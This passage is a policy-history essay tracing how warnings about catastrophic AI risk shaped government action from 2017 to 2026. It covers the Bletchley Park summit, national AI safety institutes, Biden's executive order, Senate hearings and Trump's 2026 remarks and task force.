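OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year several governments had taken up the risk that most of them had ignored in 2017. On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

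The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain turned an existing task force into the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test new models for dangerous abilities. The task force had started with £100 million, compared with the £9 million Britain had given its ethics centre five years earlier. The United States also announced a safety institute, and Japan, Singapore and others followed.

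Two days before the summit, Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In 2016, the White House had only asked companies to keep it informed. Fiction may have influenced the order too. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

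In Britain, the timing fits the view that the warnings changed policy, and the government's own statement documents the link. It is harder to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, because the two came at about the same time. The years from 2015 to 2017 offer a rough comparison, since Musk, Russell and Hassabis were already giving warnings but there was no product like ChatGPT. Those warnings led to research grants from a private donor and a resolution in California. This suggests that governments would not act on such warnings until a product like ChatGPT existed.

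The surveys give little support to the idea that the policy agenda changed because experts had become more worried. The typical researcher thought an extremely bad outcome no more likely in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers did come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but the survey that showed this was still under way in the autumn of 2023, months after Sunak had called the summit.

By 2023 a minister could type a question into a general-purpose system and see the answer, which was more persuasive than a report about a program that played a board game. The people giving the warnings were also harder to dismiss. In 2017 an official could say, with some justification, that the warnings came from people outside the field, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google so that he could speak freely about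 the dangers. That month he and the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The most important change was probably that officials now had a practical option, which was to test models before their release. Governments can hire people to do this specific job. It was cheap by government standards, it did not require anyone to settle when superintelligence would arrive, and the companies agreed to it. Sunak also had a political reason to like the idea, because it gave Britain a leading role outside the European Union. There was now a recognised problem, a workable policy and a political motive, which correspond to the three streams in Kingdon's model.

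ChatGPT did not have this effect on politicians in every country. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians only 14. Sweden's politicians may have been leaving the subject to the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act, and they also have ways to be heard outside opinion pages.

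Even when governments pay attention to a risk, the people who raised it do not necessarily decide what happens next. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified over 15 hours. In 2017, Congress heard five witnesses on AI. Most of the 21 represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look impossible or even anti-American. Leach is openly critical of the industry, but the witness list supports the concern about its influence.

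### Trump's autumn of 2026

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States had appeared bipartisan. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. An office with staff and a budget is harder to get rid of than an order, and the British and American institutes kept testing models under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

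On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

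The tone has changed markedly in about nine weeks, and the policy has changed less. Only the task force could count as a commitment, and how much of one depends on its staff, budget and powers. Trump chose an intelligence chief to run it, which suggests he sees AI risk mainly as a security matter. His condition about China is the same one American officials attached to AI policy in 2017.

Neither these remarks nor their dates show what changed the president's mind. He may have been responding to voters, since congressional elections fell in the middle of the period, or to advisers, events or some mixture of these. In 2017 Musk asked the governors for a public body that would first find out what was happening in AI and then regulate it. Nine years later Trump had announced something that might do the first of these, but he still opposed regulation.
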